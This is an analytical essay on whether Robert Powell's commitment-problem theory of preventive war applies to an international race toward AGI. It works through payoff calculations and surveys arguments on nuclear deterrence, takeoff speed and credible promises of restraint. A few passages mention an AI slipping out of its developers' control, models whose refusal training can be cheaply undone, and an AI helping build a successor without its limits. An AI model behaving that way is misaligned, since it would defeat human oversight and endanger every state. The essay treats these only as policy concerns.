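# Does Powell's commitment problem apply to races toward AGI?

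## Powell's condition for war and the argument that AGI meets it

In the study of war, a commitment problem arises when two states would both prefer some peaceful deal to fighting, but the deal fails because one of them will later have reason to break it and nothing can stop it. The clearest case is preventive war, which a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. In 2006 the political scientist Robert Powell worked out a general condition under which such deals fail, even between states that know everything about each other's strength and aims. Writers on AI strategy now apply similar reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, and to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds them. If one state is about to build such AI first, and doing so would bring military dominance, a rival that cannot rely on that state's promises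 may prefer to attack before it succeeds.

That argument works only if AGI has the features that Powell's result requires. These features are easiest to understand by starting with the problem Powell was trying to solve.

### Why war needs explaining

Wars are expensive, and both sides know this beforehand. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, showed that this makes it hard to explain why rational leaders would start them. Suppose two players are dividing $100. If either fights instead of bargaining, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each, and every split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31 leaves both better off than fighting.

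The example generalizes. Suppose state A would win a war against state B with probability p, and the war would cost them c_A and c_B, in units where everything at stake is worth 1. Then A prefers any share above p − c_A to fighting, and B prefers any division that leaves A with less than p + c_B. As long as war costs something, both states prefer any division that gives A a share between those two numbers. If one state is much stronger, this range shifts but does not disappear. The result assumes that leaders do not enjoy gambling with their country, and that the two sides can divide the stakes or trade them against something else.

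Several familiar explanations of war are incomplete. The absence of a world government to punish aggressors does not explain why states would fight when a deal would leave them better off. Declining powers have sometimes attacked rising ones, but a rising state does not want a war while it is still weak, so it has every reason to offer concessions, now and later, that are generous enough to keep the peace. An explanation of these wars must show what stops it from doing so.

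Fearon's answer is that two things can go wrong. One is private information: a state knows things about its own forces and its own resolve that others do not, and it gains by bluffing, so talk cannot reliably settle who would win or who would back down. The other is the commitment problem. (Fearon allowed that some prizes might be impossible to divide, but thought this a weak explanation in practice. Powell later argued that it is a commitment problem too. Two states that cannot share a throne could still draw lots for it, at the same odds as a war and without the destruction, if only the loser would honor the draw.)

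In Fearon's account of preventive war, unlike the popular one, the declining state need not expect an invasion. It attacks because "it fears the peace it will have to accept" once the other side has grown stronger. German leaders in 1914 worried about the growth of Russian power. A stronger Russia might never have attacked, but it could have pushed harder in the Balkans, and Austria-Hungary would have had to put up with it. Russia could have promised not to push, but in Fearon's view such a promise was so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth making. Fearon claims only that this problem made Germany much more willing to risk war, not that it caused the First World War by itself.

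### Powell's model

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) set bluffing aside and asked what happens when both sides know everything. Leaving out bluffing makes the mathematics easier, but Powell also thought that explanations based on ignorance get some wars backwards. Uncertainty about Hitler's aims was widespread in the 1930s, yet Britain became more willing to fight as it grew more certain that it faced an adversary it was unwilling to satisfy.

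Fearon described three commitment problems as if they were separate: preventive war, first-strike advantage, where each side does better if it attacks first, and bargaining over things that are themselves sources of power, such as the Golan Heights. Powell's main claim is that the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power, drives all three. A state that keeps negotiating when it could have struck first shifts power to its opponent by giving it the chance to strike first. A state that gives up a mountain pass to keep the peace also shifts power, because the neighbor that now holds the pass will demand more later.

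The model has two states dividing a stream of benefits, one "pie" per period, indefinitely. It makes four assumptions:

1. Neither state can bind itself to a future division.
2. Each state can use force to lock in some expected share of the stream.
3. Using force destroys part of the stream.
4. The shares that the two states could lock in change over time.

The leader is the state whose power is about to grow, and the rival is the other state. The leader is weak for now, so it has to offer the rival enough to prevent a war. In the current period it can offer everything the two states are dividing, which is worth 1. For later periods it can credibly promise only what it will still be willing to hand over once it is strong. It will never settle for less than it could then take by force, so the most it can promise is the value of those later periods minus that amount. If the two offers together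 are worth less than what the rival can lock in by fighting today, the rival fights.

In symbols, let δ be the weight that both states put on the next period relative to this one. Let B be the value of the whole stream, which is 1/(1 − δ), and let M₁(t) and M₂(t) be what the leader and the rival can each lock in by fighting at time t. The rival fights if

M₂(t) > 1 + δ[B − M₁(t+1)]

Since 1 + δB is just B, rearranging and subtracting M₁(t) from both sides gives Powell's general condition:

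δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

Under Powell's condition, war follows when the leader's power grows in one period by more than the bargaining surplus. The surplus is what the two sides have to divide in peace minus what they could each secure by fighting. Because the condition measures growth over a single period, the speed of the shift in power matters as well as its size.

Now suppose that the shift happens once. The leader would win a war today with probability p, and from the next period on with probability p + Δ. Any war destroys a share d of everything at stake. Suppose too that both states are very patient, so that the one period before the shift counts for almost nothing against the long future after it. By fighting now, the rival gets an average per period of

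(1 − p)(1 − d)

If it waits, it will face a leader that could take (p + Δ)(1 − d) by force and will insist on at least that much. The rival then keeps at best

1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d)

The first amount is larger than the second when

Δ(1 − d) > d

The starting balance p does not appear in the inequality, so who is stronger today matters only because p + Δ cannot exceed 1, which limits how large Δ can be. The inequality amounts to Δ > d/(1 − d), which no Δ can satisfy once d reaches one half. If any war, early or late, would destroy at least half of what is at stake, then no shift in power makes an attack worthwhile in this version of the model.

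That ceiling comes from how Powell models the losses from war. In Fearon's 1995 model, war makes each state lose a fixed amount once. Very patient states give that loss little weight against an endless stream of benefits, so in the limit any lasting decline is enough for war. In Powell's model, war destroys a share of the benefits in every future period, so patience doesn't make the loss relatively smaller.

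If p = 0.3 and Δ = 0.6, the leader's chance of winning rises from 30 to 90 percent. If war destroys a fifth of the stakes (d = 0.2), the rival gets 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 by fighting now and at most 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28 by waiting, so it fights. If war destroys two fifths (d = 0.4), the rival gets 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 by fighting and up to 1 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.46 by waiting, so there is peace. The threshold between the two outcomes is d = 0.375. The states don't have to be endlessly patient for war to occur, since with d = 0.2 the rival still fights as long as δ is above roughly 0.61.

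War in the first case destroys 0.2 of what the two sides are fighting over. The leader's expected share is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and the rival's is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. Both would do better with a permanent split of 0.6 for the rival and 0.4 for the leader, and the leader would gladly agree to it today. But after the shift the leader could get 0.72 by fighting, and the rival knows that nobody will then be able to hold the leader to 0.4.

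### Why AGI looks like the case Powell described

People who fear a preventive attack over AGI usually start from the size of the shift in power. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and Schmidt and Wang, two technology executives, distinguish two degrees of advantage. In the lesser one, a state gains weapons that let it subdue others while their nuclear deterrents still work. Their example is a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. In the greater one, which they call a "strategic monopoly," the deterrents fail as well, perhaps because AI can locate submarines and mobile launchers, or because missile defenses stop whatever survives a first strike. They add that superintelligence would be more than a single weapon, since its owner could use it to speed up every later military invention.

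They assume that "superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities." They think even the pursuit of such an advantage could tempt rivals to act while they still can. They recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. Both precedents are evidence of the temptation to attack, but neither led to an attack.

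In Powell's terms, all of this is a claim that Δ would be very large. It does not yet explain why the two states could not strike a bargain, which was Fearon's old complaint about preventive-war arguments. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, offers an explanation in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, published under the name OscarD (2025). He notes that states have a reason to keep agreements even though no world government enforces them. A state that breaks a treaty can expect other countries to shun it, trade less with it and cooperate less with its military. This check is weak, and a decisive strategic advantage would remove it. Such an advantage is a lead so great that its holder can impose its will on every other state and keep that position. Nobody could punish the holder for breaking promises it made before it had the advantage.

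Delaney thinks it more likely than not that a state that developed superintelligence alone would gain such an advantage. It might outgrow the rest of the world economically, invent new weapons or undermine its opponents' ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Other states' sovereignty would then depend on its goodwill. Delaney argues that if the leader could guarantee that it would leave other countries alone and share the new wealth, they would much rather accept its superintelligence than risk a nuclear war. Both sides would therefore prefer this deal to fighting, but there is no way to enforce it.

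A decisive advantage pushes p + Δ toward 1, so the rival's best payoff from waiting falls toward d, which is what the leader saves by not having to fight. Even d may overstate that payoff. The simple case assumes that a war after the shift would destroy as much as a war before it, but a state with a decisive advantage could presumably win with little destruction. If the later war destroys nothing in the peaceful example, where d = 0.4 today, waiting is worth 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 to the rival instead of 0.46. Fighting is still worth 0.42, so the rival now attacks. The ceiling of one half also disappears, and with these numbers the rival attacks unless a war today would destroy about 86 percent of everything at stake.

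The argument therefore depends heavily on whether AGI would let its owner fight later wars with little loss, which is a stronger claim than that its owner would probably win them. Fearon rejects the stronger claim. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of policy papers, he argues that AGI will not end mutual nuclear vulnerability.

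Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, give a different argument for the danger of war and use it against the case for racing. They observe that the case for an American race to superintelligence assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational actors that care above all about survival and understand what is coming. They do not defend these assumptions, but argue that anyone who holds them should also expect China and Russia to see an American project as a threat to their existence, and to consider attacking its data centers and chip factories before it is finished. Both attacking and doing nothing would be risky for them, and an attacker might use cyber operations or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited.

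Katzke and Futerman describe three ways the United States might race without running this risk, and each has a problem. First, its adversaries might not have realized what superintelligence means, but then they are not racing and there is no need to beat them. Second, the project might stay secret, but its energy use, construction and supply chains would probably reveal it. Third, the adversaries might think they have a good enough chance of winning the race themselves. That requires a very close race, so the leader would lack the spare time for safety that was supposed to be one benefit of a lead.

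This is an effective reply only to someone who accepts both assumptions. It also doesn't explain why the two sides wouldn't reach an agreement first, which Katzke and Futerman think they could. The full argument for a preventive war needs both Delaney's point about promises and Katzke and Futerman's point about informed rivals.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe another motive for rivals that lies outside Powell's model. Rivals may fear that the leader will lose control of its AI, which would endanger every state. Even a perfectly binding promise not to exploit AGI would not remove that fear, because a leader with the best intentions can still have an accident.

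### Explaining a war and explaining a race

Powell's model explains why a declining state attacks, but not why states race. In the model, the shift in power has an outside cause, such as uneven economic growth, and the rising state never decides whether to become stronger. Building AGI is a decision, so it needs its own explanation. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, trace an all-out race to the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and enduring advantage. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race itself as a series of games. Katzke and Futerman treat it as a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back if the other does and races only because it expects the other to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast,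 each would race whatever the other did.

The belief that AGI brings lasting dominance can lead to both a race and a war, which is probably why people confuse the two. But a state that still hopes to win the race does not expect to decline, so it has less reason to attack. The state with the strongest motive for preventive war is the one that has concluded it will lose. An intense race is therefore poor evidence that Powell's condition holds. Preventive war may be more likely when one side is clearly winning than when the race is close.

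Racing could also lead to war without any shift in power. Powell describes a separate mechanism in which a state can deter its enemy only by paying for deterrence forever, and decides that one war would be cheaper. President Eisenhower considered a similar problem in 1953, when he wrote to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. A very long and expensive AI arms race might create the same temptation even if neither side pulled ahead. The arguments about AGI above do not rely on this mechanism.

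Powell's basic model treats each state as a single actor, a simplification that matters when the model is applied to AGI. Powell relaxes it in the same article and finds another reason for war. A faction in power may choose to fight if victory would improve its chances of staying in power, even though the country as a whole would do better to settle. The faction's domestic opponents would gain by paying it to keep the peace, but they cannot commit to paying once they hold office. AGI may involve even more actors. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that large corporations finance several of the current attempts to build superintelligence, and Katzke and Futerman warn that the few people who controlled such a system would have a decisive edge over the rest of their own country. A promise of good behavior from today's government would have to bind those people too.

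The second simplification is full information. In the model, the rival knows p, Δ and d, and knows when the shift will come. Real governments would have to guess. Delaney notes that satellites can reveal how much computing capacity an adversary has, but not what algorithms it is running or how capable its unreleased systems are. Under this uncertainty, bluffing and miscalculation, which Powell deliberately set aside, are again causes of war in their own right. The rival will also act on its own estimate of Δ, which may be wrong. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) argues that even if it turns out to be technically impossible for AI to shift the balance of power dramatically, the risk of extreme preventive action may rise if adversaries see American AI development as a severe enough threat. A rival that overestimates Δ could start a war over a shift that would not have happened.

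## Whether AGI would shift military power far enough and fast enough

A rival may overestimate Δ, but its fear is justified only if a state with AGI could defeat a nuclear-armed one. Fearon thinks it could not. He argues in his chapter for the Perry World House collection that even a state with superintelligence could not safely seize large amounts of territory from an enemy able to destroy some of its cities.

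### Nuclear weapons and the size of the shift

Fearon uses North Korea to show how nuclear weapons protect a weak state. Before 1945, a country with a tiny economy and 7 percent of America's population would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless it had a strong ally. Today North Korea can deter an invasion on its own, and America's much larger arsenal has not enabled Washington to stop North Korea's weapons program. Nuclear weapons have this effect because a state can use them against another country's population without first defeating its army. Fearon compares conflict between great powers before the bomb to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and a weaker state that cares more about the outcome can keep bidding. AGI might make its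 owner much richer and its army much better, but those are advantages in the kind of conflict great powers had before nuclear weapons.

To escape this situation, the owner of AGI would need either a first strike that destroyed all of its enemy's nuclear forces or a nearly perfect defense. For the first strike, it would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at about the same time. Thousands of things would have to go right in an operation that nobody can rehearse, so Fearon doubts that AGI could reliably estimate the odds. If success depended on a thousand independent steps, each 99.9 percent reliable, the strike would succeed only about 37 percent of the time. Some things also cannot be worked out without the right information, however intelligent the AGI is. If a general chooses between two plans by tossing a coin in private, AGI cannot know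 the choice before the order goes out.

The defender also has many possible countermeasures, most of which do not require AGI. It can disconnect its command systems from outside networks, build decoys, or keep its missile submarines in Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy submarine hunters cannot follow. To get around a very good missile defense, it could smuggle small nuclear devices into the other country in advance or release underwater drones near its ports. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defenses. Fearon lacks an answer to only one threat, an AGI that could control the minds of the people who run the weapons.

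Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, think AI might locate submarines and mobile launchers. *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), gives a more detailed illustration. Suppose that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing improve ten times as fast. By 2040 the field would have made as much progress as it would have in a century at the old rate, and the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines would not yet have begun its first deployment. This thought experiment is not a forecast, but it shows a weakness in the argument from countermeasures. A submarine fleet takes decades to replace, and the methods for finding it might improve much faster. Some of Fearon's other countermeasures, such as decoys and smuggled weapons, would take less time than replacing a fleet.

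Fearon doubts the value of trying to define a superintelligence that nobody can yet conceive of. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. They add that people speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a good reason not to be certain that Fearon is right, but it isn't evidence that a disarming strike would work, and a government that ordered one would be risking its own cities on an untested prediction. Patell and Guest cite forthcoming work by Coates which also concludes, on technical grounds, that sole possession of powerful AI probably would not bring a decisive strategic advantage.

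Fearon accepts that AGI could change the military balance. It could help a state take territory that its enemy values less than survival, and better targeting might help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. AGI could also make a first strike against today's nuclear forces more likely to succeed. Fearon expects the threatened state to adapt but warns that the resulting arms race could be dangerous.

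### What a war would cost now and later

Much of the disagreement about AGI concerns whether a later war would be as destructive as one today, so it helps to give the two wars separate costs in Powell's formula. This extension is not Powell's own. Let d₀ be the share that a war today would destroy, and d₁ the share that a war would destroy after the leader has AGI. By fighting now, a very patient rival gets

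(1 − p)(1 − d₀)

and by waiting it gets at most

1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d₁)

Suppose, as before, that the leader's chance of winning rises from 30 to 90 percent.

| Cost of war today (d₀) | Cost of war later (d₁) | Rival's share if it fights now | Rival's best share if it waits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.55 | It waits |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.28 | It fights |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.10 | It fights |
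| 0.9 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.10 | It waits |

In the first row, the rival waits even though the leader will almost certainly win a later war. That war would destroy half of everything, so the leader would gain little by winning it and cannot demand very much by threatening it. If a war today would still destroy half of everything, the rival attacks once a later war would destroy less than about 28 percent.

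If Fearon's argument is right, d₁ stays high. But nuclear weapons also make d₀ high, and the last row shows that this can prevent an attack even when the rival expects to lose nearly everything. Even a rival facing certain domination would attack today only if it believed it could do so without starting a nuclear war.

It might believe this about a limited attack, such as sabotage or a cyberattack on data centers. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, writes in his chapter of the Perry World House collection that such attacks can be cheap and hard to trace, and therefore harder to deter than an open assault. But the formula probably makes them look too attractive, because it assumes that fighting permanently decides the outcome, while a small attack might only delay the leader's project by a few months. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher,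 argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. The attacks with a low d₀ may therefore be the ones least likely to stop AGI.

### How fast power could move

Fearon's early work on preventive war found that a gradual change in power need not cause war. If the leader gains only a little strength each year, it can compensate its rival for each gain with a small concession. For patient states, Powell's condition holds only if the jump in power in a single period is larger than about d/(1 − d), where d is the share of the stakes that war destroys. If war destroys a fifth of the stakes, the threshold is 0.25. A sudden jump of 0.6 is well above that, but if the same gain is spread over six years, each yearly step of 0.1 is well below it.

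The six small steps could still lead to war. Colin Krainin (2017) showed in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* that slow shifts can also cause war if they last long enough and the total shift is large enough. The rival cares about where the process ends as well as what happens next year. The leader can offer concessions during the transition, but these are limited because the transition eventually ends and the leader can never give more in one year than everything there is to divide that year.

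Suppose that the states value next year 95 percent as much as this one, and that the leader gives the rival everything during the six-year shift. Afterwards the leader insists on the 0.72 that it could take by force, leaving the rival 0.28. The rival's average share, weighted by how much it values each year, is then about 0.47. It could get 0.56 by fighting at the start, so it fights. With these numbers and a shift in equal yearly steps, peace is possible only if the shift takes ten years or more. The more patient the states are, the longer the shift has to take for peace to be possible. For very patient states, a shift spread over a few rounds is almost the same as a single jump.

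Writers on AI similarly distinguish a continuous takeoff, in which AI capability rises in steps that others can follow and respond to, from a discontinuous one, in which it jumps too fast for them to do so. The usual argument for a jump is that AI could speed up AI research, producing better AI that would speed up the research again. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues wrote that the large role of AI coding agents in building new AI systems was arguably an early stage of this process. They also cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts. More than half of the participants thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

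Faster research would not immediately produce stronger armed forces. Fearon stresses that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories to build it and an army that has learned to use it. At each stage, many people with different interests and information have to agree on what to do. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, similarly told Pruet and colleagues that how well the military absorbs AI matters most. Cyberweapons may be an exception, since they don't need factories. Fearon concedes that a one-sided advantage in cyberwarfare could greatly help conventional operations, at least for a while.

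A sudden jump in AI capability could therefore lead to a more gradual shift in military power. In the example above, a delay of five or six years does not remove the rival's reason to attack. The delay would do more to weaken that reason if the rival could use it to disperse its missiles or develop its own AGI, because either would make the total shift smaller. Krainin's result does not rule this out, since it applies to shifts that happen whatever the rival does.

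Whether the rival could catch up depends partly on how far behind it starts. In July 2026, Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* noted that the maker of a leading Chinese model had admitted it was not at the frontier. In the Perry World House collection, the arms control scholars Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect no substantial gap between the major powers in reaching AI milestones. One reason, given by the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage in the same collection, is that American companies are far from ready to stop foreign governments from stealing their models. Brundage thinks other states would then be limited mainly by how much computing power they have to run the stolen models.

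These are reasons to expect a short lead, but how much a short lead matters depends on the pace of research. If progress became ten times faster, six months would bring as much progress as five years at the old pace. A small gap today is therefore stronger evidence against a large shift if takeoff is continuous than if it is discontinuous.

### What leaders would have to believe

Levy argues in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* that the motive for preventive war comes from leaders' perceptions of how fast their state is declining, how far behind it will end up, and how likely a future war is.

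Burdette and Demelash (2025) apply this kind of reasoning to AGI in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. In *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025) quotes the four variables they use in a later version of the paper: the kind of shift in power that leaders expect, how well a preventive attack would work, what the attacker would lose by launching it, and whether conflict with the other state seems inevitable. The last includes the possibility that the other state will make extreme demands once it is stronger. Powell's model has no separate variable for how well an attack would work, because Powell assumes that a state can always lock in its expected share by fighting. This may be the model's least realistic assumption when the target is a research program whose staff and software might survive the attack.

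Burdette and Demelash work through three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low. They think the danger is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if those leaders also expect the change to be rapid and the first state's lead to last. They also find that a state is more likely to go to war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop another state from getting one.

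Powell's reasoning can explain the finding about monopolies. The state with the monopoly has already won the race, but if it expects others to catch up, it now stands to lose power. Suppose it would win a war today with probability 0.9, and this will fall to 0.5 once its enemy also has AGI. If a war today would destroy a tenth of the stakes and a later war would destroy half, it gets 0.81 by attacking and at most 0.75 by waiting, so it attacks. If the enemy's nuclear weapons mean that a war today would also destroy half, attacking is worth only 0.45, so it waits. A monopolist may be more dangerous than a state that is behind because it can use AGI in the attack, but nuclear weapons would restrain it too, for the reason Fearon gives.

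Simulations are less reassuring. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to superintelligence in which states that were falling behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Players in a game may accept its premise more readily than a real government would, so this is weak evidence about how likely war is, but better evidence about what people do once they believe the premise. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports a similar result from a series of RAND exercises on how the US government should respond to AGI. Participants who thought AGI gave the first mover an advantage wanted a more aggressive response.

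Mueller concludes that leaders' expectations about AGI matter more for stability than what it can actually do. He therefore advises the leading state not to exaggerate AGI's military potential to an insecure rival, though he admits that companies looking for investment have strong reasons to exaggerate it. He also doubts that China's leaders would necessarily want to attack. They might be content to copy the technology after the Americans develop it, and put it to better use. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes that skepticism that today's language models will lead to superintelligence seems more common among influential people in China than in the United States. It also predicts that China will follow American projects closely. If China does, clear evidence against the skeptics' view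 might change their minds.

The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is the long period before AGI arrives, when governments don't know what their rivals have and may assume the worst. She argues that faster development could be safer if the main governments could observe enough of each other's progress. This would reduce the risk of a war caused by bluffing or miscalculation, but it would do nothing about Powell's commitment problem and could make it worse, because a rival that sees a large and rapid shift coming has a clearer reason to attack. Uncertainty can also restrain a rival. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that intelligence about the other side's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack.

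Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make war less likely. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with another nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But they compare the situation to the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States risked nuclear war. They think either country might take that risk to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion.

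That disbelief was already weakening in Washington before Rendall and colleagues' paper appeared. In the summer of 2026, thezvi reported in the AI newsletter *AI #179 Part 2* that a Democrat and a Republican in Congress had introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, and quoted Senator Mark Warner as saying that America needed to win the AI race, but not with "no guardrails at all." Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

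None of this shows that American leaders expect AGI to bring military domination. A politician can worry about losing control of AI without believing that it would defeat a nuclear power, and can talk about a race while thinking mainly of jobs and markets. Rendall and colleagues also point out that the US government has repeatedly loosened its controls on advanced chip sales to China, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that the first state to build superintelligence will dominate the other.

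## Whether the leader could credibly promise restraint or share the gains

The two states in Powell's model divide a fixed flow of benefits, so in peacetime whatever one gains the other loses. AGI might make the flow much larger. A rival could then lose most of its share and still end up richer than before, which gives the leader something to offer. The model does not include this possibility, but it is easy to add.

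### What growth does to the rival's choice

Suppose that AGI multiplies later output by G, and that a war today would stop anyone from building it. A very patient rival still gets (1 − p)(1 − d) by fighting, but waiting is now worth up to

G × [1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d)]

With the earlier numbers (p = 0.3, Δ = 0.6 and d = 0.2), the rival compares 0.56 with 0.28G. It fights only if G is below 2, so doubling output is enough for peace. Burdette and Demelash list the expectation of explosive growth as a dangerous belief, but in this calculation growth on its own makes peace easier.

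The result no longer holds if the leader could later take everything at no cost, because the rival's share would then be zero however large G is. If the leader would instead have a 90 percent chance of winning a costless war, the rival keeps a tenth, and output has to grow 5.6 times before the rival prefers to wait.

Growth also stops discouraging an attack if the winner of a war gets AGI anyway. G then multiplies both sides of the comparison and cancels out, so the rival again chooses between 0.56 from attacking and 0.28 from not attacking, and it attacks. For very patient states, a war that only delays AGI by a few years comes close to this case.

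The calculation also represents survival as a share of output. A government that expects its country to lose its independence may not see a tenth of a much richer world's output as compensation.

Growth reduces the share of output that the leader must promise the rival. If output grows tenfold, the rival needs only 5.6 percent of it to do as well as it would by fighting. The leader could easily give up that much, but the rival has to believe that a leader able to take everything would still hand it over.

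### What makes a promise believable

Patell and Guest examine how the United States could credibly promise not to threaten other states' survival, even if AI would make doing so easy. They argue that this restraint would serve U.S. interests because it could prevent a very destructive war. They note that during the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of for winning a nuclear war.

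A promise made today would have to hold after the leader has become far stronger, which Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem. A penalty that looks enormous now may be trivial to a country that AI has made many times richer. Good behavior by a state that others can still punish is also poor evidence of how it will behave when they can't. Patell and Guest also describe a type-shift problem, in which the government itself may change, either because new leaders take office or because the current ones become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach.

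Ordinary concern for reputation is probably too weak to overcome these problems. American voters may not want to punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if their country gains from it. Patell and Guest, like Delaney, expect foreign governments to have little influence over a state with a decisive strategic advantage. Reputation would still matter somewhat, since a country might rather be admired for its prosperity than rule as a tyrant.

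A state can also try to make its promise believable by giving something up to back it. Patell and Guest compare four ways of doing this in a simple game. The leader is either restrained or aggressive, and only the leader knows which. It sends a signal, and the rival decides whether to attack. If the rival holds back, the leader gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it.

| Signal | What the leader pays | Would it restrain an aggressive leader? |
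|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | A penalty later, only if it breaks the promise | Only if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from domination |
| Sunk cost | A price now, whatever it does later | No |
| Installment cost | A price later, whatever it does | No |
| Reducible cost | A price now, which it recovers by keeping the promise | Only if the price is at least as large as the gain from domination |

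Sunk and installment costs would persuade the rival of the leader's restraint only if a restrained leader were willing to accept higher costs than an aggressive one. But an aggressive leader has more to gain from avoiding a preventive war, since peace gives it the chance to dominate everyone later, so it will accept any cost that a restrained leader would.

Tying hands and reducible costs can work because how much the leader ultimately loses depends on how it uses its advantage. If the penalty for breaking its promise exceeds the value of domination, even an aggressive leader will keep the promise, so the rival doesn't need to know whether the leader is aggressive. But a penalty that large is hard to find.

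Patell and Guest also calculate how much doubt a rival can tolerate. If a preventive war would do the rival harm c and domination would do it harm V, it will refrain from attacking only if the chance that the leader will turn aggressive is no more than c/V. If domination would be ten times as bad as a preventive war, a risk above 10 percent is enough for it to attack. They apply this threshold even to a leader facing a sufficient penalty. That seems too pessimistic, because by their own reasoning such a penalty would also restrain an aggressive leader. The threshold matters if the penalty is too small, or if later leaders want domination more than anyone expected when setting the penalty.

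A leader could instead try to make domination impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. It might build AI that lacks the dangerous abilities, or that refuses to use them even when its operators order it to. But developers cannot yet make AI refuse reliably, and anyone with a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) can cheaply undo its training to refuse.

The rival would also have to know that every system it can see is safe and that no secret system exists. An AI that refuses to design weapons might still make discoveries that people turn into weapons, or help build a successor without the same limits. Patell and Guest consider binding every successor to those limits too, but this could make it harder to correct an AI whose goals turned out to be wrong.

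### Measures the leader could take

Some AI developers already write model specifications, documents that set out how a system should behave. Patell and Guest suggest adding a guarantee to respect other states' sovereignty. They also suggest a public process for changing the text, and audits if anyone removes the guarantee. These measures would signal an intention to respect sovereignty, even if people could get around them.

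Congress could also take more control over first strikes, but the law's wording would matter. A 2014 war powers bill covered combat operations involving members of the armed forces if the operations lasted more than a week or the president expected them to. An AI-enabled strike might involve no soldiers and be over much sooner.

Under an escrow arrangement, a third party would hold assets that the United States would lose if it broke its word. This could fail if an aggressive government waited until it got the assets back, or became so rich that it no longer cared about them. Patell and Guest see AI chips as a promising asset to use. The United States could keep many of its chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. A government with a decisive advantage might try to take the chips by force, but it would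 have to strike its main target and the host at the same time.

Automatic degradation would not need the host. If sensors detected an American first strike, a mechanism would lock or destroy important American assets, for example by cutting the power to military data centers. Similarly, under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, UN sanctions would return automatically after a complaint of serious violations unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. But an enemy that could fake evidence of a first strike could use the degradation mechanism to weaken the United States, and the mechanism might not cover new weapons built outside the system.

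Weapons could also have built-in limits, such as a missile that shuts down if it enters an adversary's airspace. This is simpler than recognizing a first strike, because the missile only has to determine its location. The rival would still need to know that most of the arsenal had such limits and that nobody could remove them.

Patell and Guest acknowledge that escrow, automatic degradation and weapons of this kind go far beyond what Washington would consider today. They think it would be difficult to reassure a rival that is certain both that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and that it wants to use that advantage for domination. Doing so, they think, might require both major policy changes and technical breakthroughs.

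They are more hopeful about a rival that is unsure. Suppose it sees a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States will get one if it is, and a 50 percent chance that the United States would then use it for domination. The overall risk of domination is 12.5 percent, just above the 10 percent threshold in the earlier example. If the United States could reduce the last probability to 30 percent, the overall risk would fall to 7.5 percent and the rival would hold back.

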